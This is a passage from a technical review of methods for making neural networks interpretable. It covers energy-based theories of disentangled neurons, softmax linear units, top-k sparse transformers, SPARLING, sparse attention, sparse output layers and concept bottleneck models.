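Each neuron's energy is its variance plus the square of its average, and the average equals the bias because the factors average zero. Both pairs carry the same information with the same variance, so their energies differ only because of their biases. Without the non-negativity constraint, neither pair would need a bias, so both would have an energy of 0.67a² and rotation symmetry would return.

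The first theorem extends this to any number of neurons and factors. Let M be the table of weights from factors to neurons, σ² the variance of each factor and C the total variance of the neurons, which the theorem holds fixed so that the network cannot save energy by switching everything off. With the smallest possible biases, the energy is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \Big(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \ne l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|$$

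The double sum runs over pairs of weights within each neuron j. It is zero only if every neuron has at most one non-zero weight, and so depends on at most one factor. For the mixed pair it adds 1.92a², which is the difference in the table. Several neurons may depend on the same factor, since copies add no extra penalty if they share the variance.

### A correction to the theory

Whittington and colleagues' second theorem covers the more realistic case where the network isn't given the factors e directly and has to reproduce data x = De from a layer z, where the matrix D mixes the factors. The theorem assumes that the columns of D are orthogonal and equally long, and that the sum of the squared read-out weights is fixed. Among all non-negative layers that reproduce the data exactly, those with the lowest energy again have at most one factor per neuron.

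The published version of this theorem was wrong. It did not require the activations to be a linear function of the factors, and without that requirement the conclusion fails. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, Whittington and colleagues added the missing assumption and a counterexample with two factors, uniform between −1 and 1, and four neurons:

$$u = \frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad v = \frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(u),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(v),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-u),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)\big)$$

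Subtracting the third neuron from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives v, so the next layer can recover both factors. Although every neuron mixes the two factors, the energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear layer with the same read-out weights. The energy is lower because a linear neuron needs a bias to stay above zero, whereas each of these four neurons outputs zero half of the time.

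Replacing u and v with e₁ and e₂ in this construction gives four neurons that each follow a single factor. Their energy is also 2/3, because u² + v² = e₁² + e₂², so low energy still allows readable neurons here but no longer favours them. The corrected theorem doesn't cover networks of this kind, and Whittington and colleagues say their evidence for nonlinear layers is experimental.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a related result that does allow nonlinear networks. It applies to classifiers and assumes that the hidden factors are never negative and usually small. They first show that, given enough neurons, the part of the layer that affects the predictions must be linear in the factors. If there are exactly as many neurons as factors, non-negativity and low energy then guarantee one factor per neuron. The counterexample does not contradict this result, because it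 has twice as many neurons as factors and its factors can be negative.

In their simulations, a linear map could recover the factors from every network. Single neurons matched single factors only when the network had a ReLU output and the factors were sparse and non-negative, and even then only after long training. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made this considerably faster. Outside a simulation, the hardest condition to meet is having exactly as many neurons as factors, because nobody knows how many factors a set of photographs contains. With too few neurons, the best network generally distorts the factors nonlinearly.

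### Which constraints are necessary

Whittington and colleagues tested their theory on networks trained to predict mixtures of six independent factors. In shallow linear networks, neurons specialised in single factors only when non-negativity and the penalties on activations and weights were all present. Deep ReLU networks trained on the same data separated the factors in every layer. When they cubed the inputs, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, the factors stayed mixed in the early layers and separated only in the later ones. Single neurons are therefore more likely to be readable near the output, where the activations have become roughly linear in the factors.

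In these experiments, an L1 sparsity penalty was no substitute for non-negativity, whether applied to activations or to weights. To see why, suppose two factors are uniform between −1 and 1, and the neurons may be negative. The average absolute activations add up to 1 if each neuron follows one factor, but to 0.94 if each mixes both equally, so the penalty favours mixing.

The result is different for categories, only one of which is present at a time. As in sparse coding, the L1 penalty is then lower for one active neuron than for several with the same total energy. In an autoencoder trained on six categories, a sparsity penalty separated them as well as the other constraints did. Whether a sparsity penalty helps therefore depends on whether the factors are sparse.

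### The range of the factors matters more than their independence

The energy argument assumes independent factors, but only to ensure that both factors can reach their extremes at once. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this condition is what matters. One neuron can encode 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂, or two neurons can encode 0.8e₁ and 0.6e₂ separately. The two neurons need biases of 0.8a and 0.6a, whose squares add up to a². The mixed neuron's bias depends on which combinations of the factors occur in the data.

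| Combinations that occur | Lowest value of 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂ | Squared bias of the mixed neuron | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (a square) | −1.4a | 1.96a² | Separate |
| Those within a distance a of zero (a disc) | −a | a² | Equal |
| Those whose absolute values add up to at most a (a diamond) | −0.8a | 0.64a² | Mixed |

If the data fill these shapes evenly, the factors are uncorrelated in all three cases. Cutting off the corners of the square is enough to make mixing more efficient, because the mixed neuron no longer needs a bias large enough for both factors to be at their extremes at once.

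For linear autoencoders, Dorrell and colleagues derive a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Shift each factor so that its average is zero, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. With two factors, the neurons separate if, for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

$$\big(\min(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2)\big)^2 + 2w_1 w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2) > (w_1 \min s_1)^2 + (w_2 \min s_2)^2$$

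where each minimum is over the data points. Strongly correlated factors can satisfy this, as long as every extreme combination appears at least once. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best network from separate to mixed neurons. This sensitivity comes from the requirement of perfect reconstruction, and a network that may make small errors can ignore very rare points.

Nonlinear networks showed the same tendency. In one task, the network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions it was in and its position within that region. When the data included every combination of region and position, ReLU and energy penalties produced separate neurons for the two answers. Leaving out the corner combinations, where both answers are at their extremes, produced neurons that mixed the two. Removing the diagonal combinations kept the neurons separate,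 and correlations that kept all the corners caused less mixing than removing corners did. Someone who can choose the training data may therefore get more readable neurons by including the corner combinations, even if only in a few examples.

The theory also applies to a puzzle about grid cells, which are neurons in rodents that fire at regularly spaced positions. In one study their firing pattern shifted towards rewards, and in another it continued to encode position alone. Position and reward were statistically dependent in both studies, so statistical independence cannot explain the difference. But the first study kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, while the second also scattered rewards at random, so every combination of position and reward was possible. When Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on simulated rooms, the networks used separate neurons for position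 and reward unless the rewards had fixed places in every room.

A neuron may also look mixed because the experimenter has overlooked the factor it follows. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed one object. An experimenter who knew of only two objects would find that the third object's neurons responded to both of the others. Before calling a neuron polysemantic, it helps to check whether an unlabelled property explains its activity better.

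Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues assume that the factors' effects on the data do not overlap. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the exact condition to any linear mixture of factors. If two factors affect the data in similar ways, the penalty on weights favours encoding them together, which can mix factors that the network would otherwise separate. With other combinations of factors, the same overlap can lead the network to separate factors it would otherwise mix.

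The same paper examines when one factor should occupy two kinds of neurons, one more active at high values and the other at low values. For a quantity I that is never negative, a single kind uses less energy if

$$P(I = 0) > \frac{(\text{mean of } I)^2}{\text{mean of } I^2}$$

For example, if I is zero on some inputs and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 3/7. A feature that is absent from more than about 43% of inputs then needs only neurons that rise with it. A more common feature gets both neurons that rise with it and neurons that fall as it rises. Such a pair is still readable, although it lowers the MIG.

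## Sparse activations and sparse attention

Activation sparsity limits how many neurons are active at once, which non-negativity does not do. An ordinary ReLU layer may have hundreds of active neurons on a single word, and anyone who wants to explain the output has to read them all. Sparsity should also discourage superposition, because a feature spread over several neurons uses up several of the few activations available. Early results in language models were disappointing, but those from 2026 are better.

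### Softmax linear units

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and layers of neurons that process each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in the layers of neurons. Their function multiplies each neuron's sum by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

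The neurons of a layer therefore compete. If their sums are (4, 1, 4, 1), the outputs are roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes almost unchanged. A feature with the same energy spread over four neurons, as in (2, 2, 2, 2), shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This is a soft form of sparsity, since small activations shrink without becoming exactly zero.

The function made neurons easier to read, but models that used it predicted only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then applied layer normalization to the function's output, subtracting the average activation and dividing by the standard deviation. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters predicted about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

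To measure readability, members of the team spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the passages that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the constraint raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, which could easily be chance because the team checked just 60 neurons from each model. The increase may be smaller because neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

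A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but the old nonlinearity scored about halfway between the other two, so competition between neurons probably accounts for only part of the gain.

### Features hidden in small activations

The normalization that restored performance can also undo the effect of the softmax. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0) and (4, 1, 3, 0) give the same result. When the softmax shrinks a feature that spreads over many neurons, the normalization can enlarge it again for the next layer. Someone who reads the activations before the normalization sees values near zero and may conclude that the feature is absent.

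Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalization than before it. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron. It fits their suspicion that the models contain some features that line up with neurons and dominate when present, and others that are spread across neurons and matter mainly when the first kind is absent.

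If so, the 60% figure is too optimistic, because it depends only on strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for models whose design favours clean strong activations.

### Why a single active neuron can still be polysemantic

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can spread over several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

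They explain this with a small example. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each has a different correct next word. The layer has one neuron, which is either on or off. Training a language model minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct word. The last column gives the squared error for comparison.

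| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, ⅓ each | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, ½ each | C or D, ½ each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The polysemantic neuron has the lower cross-entropy, so training on cross-entropy favours it. The two neurons have equal squared error here, and Bricken and colleagues point out that the monosemantic neuron may even have the lower squared error for some sets of features. This is one reason they turned to sparse autoencoders, which are trained on squared error. They concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model.

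However, the example depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, of which at most one is on, the layer can use one each for A, B and C and leave all three off for D. The cross-entropy is then zero and every neuron is monosemantic. Real text has far more than four features, so a wide layer can weaken the incentive to share neurons but not remove it. Still, the three-neuron case suggests testing strict sparsity in wide layers.

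### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test in a small language model with five layers of neurons. Each layer computes

$$\text{output} = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

where x is a list of 256 numbers from the residual stream, V_in holds the incoming weights and V_out the outgoing ones. If top-k leaves the activations (0.9, 0, 0, 0.5), the output is 0.9 times the first neuron's outgoing weights plus 0.5 times the fourth's. However wide the layer is, a reader never has to add up more than K contributions.

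Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each layer has M × 256 neurons, and at most K of them can be active on any token. The models cover every combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64, doubling each time) and five limits (K of 8, 16, 32 or 64, or no limit). The researchers studied the model with M = 32 and K = 8 most closely. In each of its layers, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons, or about 0.1%, are active on any token.

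The next table adds the smallest network and the confidence intervals to the scores given earlier.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Automated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest baseline | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Loss-matched baseline | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Width-matched baseline | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

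All four networks use ReLU, so their activations are all non-negative. The last two have the same width and differ only in top-k, so top-k explains the gain of 0.2 between them.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and could name a concept for each. One responds to verbs of planning, another to the moral at the end of a story. Some concepts are narrow, such as the comma after a character has spoken.

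With softmax linear units, a network can represent features in small activations that normalization then enlarges. Top-k prevents this for all but eight activations by setting the rest to exactly zero. The weaker of those eight could still represent additional features, which the automated test would seldom detect because it picks passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. For example, one of the 20 neurons is most active on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but two of the four weakly activating passages shown in the paper contain no surprise.

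### Small circuits

The model gives "eat" a probability of 98% after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that preserve 95% of this probability when all others are set to zero. Some in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to hunger or to a named character, and those in the last three layers raise the probability of "eat". When the team forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so this intervention put the network in a state that cannot occur naturally.

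The team repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Of the 16 circuits, 15 reached the 95% threshold within 50 neurons, with a median size of 12 and a range from 3 to 49. The model gave its answer a probability of at least 80% on every prompt, so less certain predictions may need larger circuits. The team reported no circuit sizes for the baselines, so it is unclear how much top-k reduced circuit size.

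A small circuit may also be only one of several routes to the same answer. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". But removing only those three left "mirror" with 90% of its original probability. Removing the 11 neurons for "eat" left "eat" with only 20%, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

### Using known neurons to test other methods

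The true features of most networks are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. The Sparse Transformer allows a partial check, because each layer's output is a known sum of outgoing weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of the middle layer. To make the task easier, they gave it exactly 8,192 entries, of which 8 could be active. For each neuron, they then found the learned direction closest to its outgoing weights. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was only 0.465.

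A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of from the output itself, reached 0.709. Its advantage held for other values of K and other kinds of sparsity. This supports the earlier concern that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using features that differ from those the network uses in its computation.

The team also compressed the same sparse layer by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons, without top-k, to imitate it. On average, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a neuron in the ordinary layer responded to. One neuron in the ordinary layer responded to both parts of the body and expressions of time. The result supports the idea that neurons become polysemantic when a layer has too few of them, although the two layers differed in their use of top-k as well as in width.

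### The cost in width

Across the 35 models, the loss roughly follows

$$\text{loss} = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this 3% increase, M^0.038 has to rise by the same factor, so the layer must be 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as wide. Given the confidence intervals of the two exponents, the required widening could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3 times.

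Even that range may be too narrow, because the formula is less accurate for the most important model. With M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466, an error more than half as large as the predicted effect of cutting K from 64 to 8. Going from no limit to K = 8 also hurts performance more, since the loss-matched baseline has only an eighth as many neurons.

Width cannot grow indefinitely at a fixed K, because more neurons die as width increases, despite the periodic reinitialization. The share of dead neurons was negligible up to M = 16, but at M = 64 it reached 15.7% with K = 16 and was higher with K = 8.

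Wide layers also take more computation, because top-k has to compare every neuron's activation before it can discard any. Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this work by dividing the neurons into groups, called experts, and using a small additional network to choose which experts to run for each token. According to Korznikov and colleagues, such models routinely make layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation, which suggests a way to build larger sparse models. But these models are usually designed for efficiency, and their units remain polysemantic. Any number of neurons may be active within a chosen expert, so nothing pushes a single neuron to specialise.

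These results weaken the conclusion reached in 2023 but do not overturn it. Strict sparsity can make most neurons in a language model easy to describe, and the model predicts as well as an ordinary one with narrower layers. Bricken and colleagues had doubted that a *fully* monosemantic model was possible, and an average score of 0.866 does not settle whether it is. Children's stories also contain a limited range of concepts, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be nearly enough for them but far too few for general text. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Softmax linear units worked less well in the largest model, so success with five layers is only weak evidence that strict sparsity would work with a hundred.

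### Recovering concepts that nobody labelled

Extreme sparsity is easier to justify when the task itself depends on a few concepts. Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023), in *SPARLING*, use it to recover such concepts from nothing but inputs and final answers. The first part of their network looks at small patches of the input and ends in a layer that computes

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - t)$$

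Each update moves the threshold t a tenth of the way towards the value that only a fraction δ of the current inputs z exceeds, instead of adjusting t by gradient descent. If δ is 1%, for example, t approaches the 99th percentile of those inputs. δ starts high because a very small value would leave too little signal to learn from at first. Whenever accuracy on validation data passes a target, the algorithm multiplies δ by 0.75 and resets the target to that accuracy. The target then falls slowly until the network can meet it again. Gupta and colleagues report that other penalties on activations typically make 50–90% of them zero, whereas their method can make more than 99.9% zero.

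They tested it on three artificial tasks. In the first, the input is a noisy image of 100 × 100 pixels with three to six digits in a rough circle, and the answer lists the digits counterclockwise from the smallest. The training data doesn't indicate where any digit is, or even that the image contains separate digits. The sparse layer has ten neurons at each of 10,000 positions, or 100,000 activations in total. An average image has 4.5 digits, so in an ideal layer, with one nonzero activation per digit, 99.9955% of the activations would be zero. The other tasks were to turn pictures of formulas into LaTeX code and to transcribe recordings of five to ten spoken digits.

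In all three, the trained neurons mostly corresponded to single symbols. The average rates of false detections and of confusions between symbols were below 10%. So was the rate of missed symbols, except in the formulas, where the network often missed fraction bars and parentheses. It could produce the correct code without them, and the method is limited to finding concepts that the answer requires. On the spoken digits, the method also worked for speakers not in the training data.

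Gupta and colleagues confirmed through interventions that the rest of the network used these neurons as expected. They took 1,000 correctly answered examples and changed every instance of one symbol in the sparse layer to another, such as every 3 to an 8. The answer changed in exactly the right way in 99.3% of cases for the digit images, 86.1% for the formulas and 93.4% for the recordings.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a network with few wrong answers must have found the right concepts:

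- The concepts are small patterns that do not appear close together.
- They contain all the information that the answer depends on.
- The answer does not ignore any type of concept or treat two types as the same.
- The layer is exactly as sparse as the true concepts.

The error in the concepts is then at most k times the error in the answers. For the digit images, however, the formula in the proof makes k roughly a million, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the network gets fewer than one image in a million wrong. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem. A more realistic task, predicting where cells cut and rejoin RNA, violates the theorem's conditions. The method did better than chance on this task but could not locate the relevant sites precisely.

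The required sparsity is strict. Letting two or three times as many activations through often caused far more confusion between symbols, while making the layer sparser raised the error in the answers. Gupta and colleagues removed most of the error that sparsity added by freezing the first part of the network, taking out the threshold and retraining the second part. But the second part then presumably also receives the weak activations that the threshold used to block, so a reader can no longer be sure that the strong ones explain the answer.

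### Why forcing class selectivity is expensive

Instead of limiting activity and hoping that neurons specialise, one could reward specialisation directly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this for classes of images. They defined a neuron's selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on ships and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds only to ships scores 1. They added the network's average selectivity to the training loss, with a sign that either rewarded or discouraged it, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

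Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, even with the weakest reward tested. The strongest reward cut accuracy from about 52% to 25%. Discouraging selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped. When average selectivity dropped from 0.35 to 0.22, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, a network with almost no selectivity lost only about two percentage points. Two further tests indicated that selectivity had not simply shifted from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

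This is strong evidence against rewarding class selectivity, but weak evidence about sparse activations. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether their reward had made the networks sparse and found that most neurons were still active on at least 80% of the images, even after accuracy had clearly dropped. Like class consistency, selectivity gives low scores to readable neurons that serve several classes, such as one for wheels. Making that neuron respond only to cars or only to aeroplanes would destroy a useful feature. A constraint should therefore limit how many neurons respond without prescribing what they respond to.

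### Attention weights are constrained activations

In each transformer layer, several attention heads determine how much information each token receives from the others. A head calculates a score for every available token and turns the scores into weights with softmax. We can treat these weights as activations that are already constrained to be nonnegative and add up to one. However, they are not sparse, because softmax never returns exactly zero.

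Sparsemax replaces softmax with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - z\rVert^2, \qquad p_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i p_i = 1$$

The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero. This is soft thresholding again, with a threshold that depends on the input. For the scores (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), keeping all three tokens would give τ = (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3, which would make the third weight negative. Keeping only the first two gives τ = (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4 and the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0). Softmax would give (0.45, 0.37, 0.18).

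A variant called sparsegen controls the sparsity with a setting λ, which is below 1. It is equivalent to dividing the scores by 1 − λ and then applying sparsemax. With λ = 0.5 the example becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0), and with λ = 0.8 it becomes (1, 0, 0).

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that sparse attention weights may not show which words mattered, because attention usually applies to internal representations, each of which already combines information from several words. In "not a good film", the representation at "film" may already contain the negation, so a weight of zero on "not" would not remove that word's influence.

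They tested this on two kinds of network that classified film reviews and newsgroup posts. One measure was how widely the influence on each internal representation was spread over the words of the text, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. In one network for film reviews, it was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. The largest drop in any comparison was from 0.73 to 0.63, which still leaves many influential words. In the film reviews, attention weights also matched the importance of the input words less well as attention became sparser.

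Meister and colleagues also report negative correlations, between −0.41 and −0.94, between λ and the spread of influence on the final prediction, and conclude that sparser attention spreads influence more widely. This evidence is unclear because they define a larger λ as sparser, so a negative correlation should mean the opposite. They also acknowledge that measures of word importance are not a ground truth, and they mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention made explanations more useful. Their central objection holds regardless of these results: a short list of attended positions is a short list of words only if each position mainly represents its own word.

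### Making attention sparse after pretraining

In a transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention. If attention is sparse in every layer, less mixing can take place before the weights that someone wants to read. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, achieve this in finished language models with further training. They place an on-off gate on every connection between two tokens:

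$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^{T}k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \big[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d})\big]V$$

Here q_i and k_j are the lists of numbers used to calculate attention scores, d is their length, and V holds the information passed between tokens. The gate for tokens i and j is 1 with probability σ(q_iᵀk_j) and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies each softmax weight by its gate. The gated weights don't have to add up to one, so a head can give every token zero weight when it is not needed. Sparsemax can't do this because it always gives some token a positive weight. Top-k attention has a similar problem because it keeps the same number of connections for every token.

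The sum of all the gate probabilities is the expected number of open connections. Training minimises this number while keeping the prediction loss below a target τ:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[\text{expected connections} + \lambda\,(\text{prediction loss} - \tau)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights. When the prediction loss is below the target, λ falls and the pressure to close gates becomes relatively stronger. When the loss is too high, λ rises and prediction takes priority. The researcher thus chooses an acceptable loss instead of guessing the strength of a penalty. Barez and colleagues trace the approach to SPARTAN, a model that learns how objects in a scene affect one another.

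| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Their predictions therefore became slightly worse, although Draye and colleagues say the models retained the original loss. In GPT-2, a head uses far fewer than one connection per token on average.

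The circuits for particular tasks became simpler too. In one task, the model sees a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, and must supply the missing letter. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. In the best cases across their tasks, the sparse models needed a quarter as many attention heads and a hundredth as many connections between parts. For each model, the team reported results from whichever method of switching parts off gave the smallest circuits. In the copying task, the remaining heads showed a pattern known from other research, in which each token attends a fixed distance back, to the token to be copied.

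This partly answers Meister and colleagues, because the test switches parts of the network off instead of assuming that attention weights reveal influence. Sparse attention does not make the neurons between the attention layers more readable, so Draye and colleagues still needed transcoders to follow individual features from layer to layer. Transcoders add the uncertainty of a second model. But sparse attention made it much easier to tell which heads carried information from one feature to another. A model with both sparse attention and top-k neurons might not need transcoders, but its neurons would have to be trained under the top-k constraint, whereas gates can be added to attention after pretraining.

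## Sparse weights, in the last layer or in the whole network

Sparse weights give a reader a short list of connections that stays the same for every input, whereas sparse activations give a short list of neurons that changes with the input. Starting with the output layer takes the least compute because the rest of the network doesn't need retraining.

### A sparse output layer on a finished network

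Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations before it. In ResNet-50, a common image network, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes has a weight for each of 2,048 neurons, so this layer alone has about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, froze everything before the output layer and fitted new output weights β by minimising

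$$\text{loss}(\beta) + \lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big]$$

This penalty is called the elastic net. The L1 part makes most weights exactly zero. The squared part helps when two neurons carry nearly the same information. If they are identical, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so with L1 alone, training could end at either pair. The sum of squares is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the elastic net keeps both neurons.

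The procedure starts with λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it in small steps and records the output layer at each one. These layers range from empty to dense. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. With their solver, computing the full series for ImageNet took hours on a single graphics processor.

About 20 neurons per class were enough for ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of the dense and sparse layers with all their weights, with only the largest weights (ten for images, five for text), and with only the rest.

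| Task | Dense: all | Largest | Others | Sparse: all | Largest | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places, 10 classes | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |

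The change in accuracy ranges from a loss of six percentage points on Places to a gain on insults. Listing a dense layer's largest weights is a risky way to explain it, as the results on film reviews show. With only its top five neurons, the dense layer did little better than guessing, and without them it was as accurate as before. In the sparse layer, the top five neurons account for the whole result.

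### What people could do with the sparse layer

Wong and colleagues ran a version of forward simulation with online workers. Each worker saw the weights of five neurons behind one class and pictures of what activates those neurons, but not the name of the class. The worker then chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

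Five neurons are a quarter of what a typical sparse class uses but a tiny part of the dense layer's 2,048, so the workers with the dense layer saw much less of the relevant evidence. Readers face the same problem in practice. But the gap comes from how many neurons matter, and is little evidence of whether each one is readable. Sparsifying the last layer leaves the neurons themselves unchanged. Most of the pictures in the paper come from networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading images, because the neurons of ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

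Even so, the method found a real fault in a classifier of toxic comments. Researchers had retrained the classifier because it treated mentions of religions and nationalities as evidence of toxicity. The sparse layer revealed that the retrained version treated such words as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version label 74% of them as harmless. The same edit worked on 62% of them when the retrained classifier had its original dense last layer, so the sparse layer did not cause the fault.

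Errors were also easier to trace. For over 30% of the ImageNet photographs that the sparse version got wrong, setting a single neuron's activation to zero corrected the answer. Workers who saw a picture of what that neuron responds to found the pattern in the photograph about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for a random neuron.

### Output layers over named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, each neuron that feeds the output layer is trained to predict one concept named in advance, such as "yellow beak". The output layer receives no other input, so an explanation consists of a few concept names and their weights.

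A neuron's name may not describe everything the neuron passes on. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as information about the answer that reaches the output layer but is not in the concept labels. Suppose two species both have yellow beaks, but the "yellow beak" neuron usually outputs 0.83 for one and 0.79 for the other. The output layer can use this difference to tell the species apart, even though both have the same "yellow beak" label.

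Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how far this can go. They replace the concept neurons with random weighted sums of the d activations in the layer before. With k random "concepts", the expected squared error in imitating any linear classifier on those activations is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, and it is zero once k reaches d. A case with two activations, a and b, shows why. Call one random sum "wings" and another "beak":

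$$\text{wings} = a + 2b, \qquad \text{beak} = a - b, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{3}(\text{wings} + 2\,\text{beak})$$

The output layer can recover a, and it can recover b in the same way, so it can do whatever the original network did. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero output weights per class. They suggest a limit of five, few enough for a person to inspect. The next table gives accuracy at that limit for random concepts, an earlier method (LF-CBM), and their own method, which uses an object detector to check that a concept is visible in the training images.

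| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

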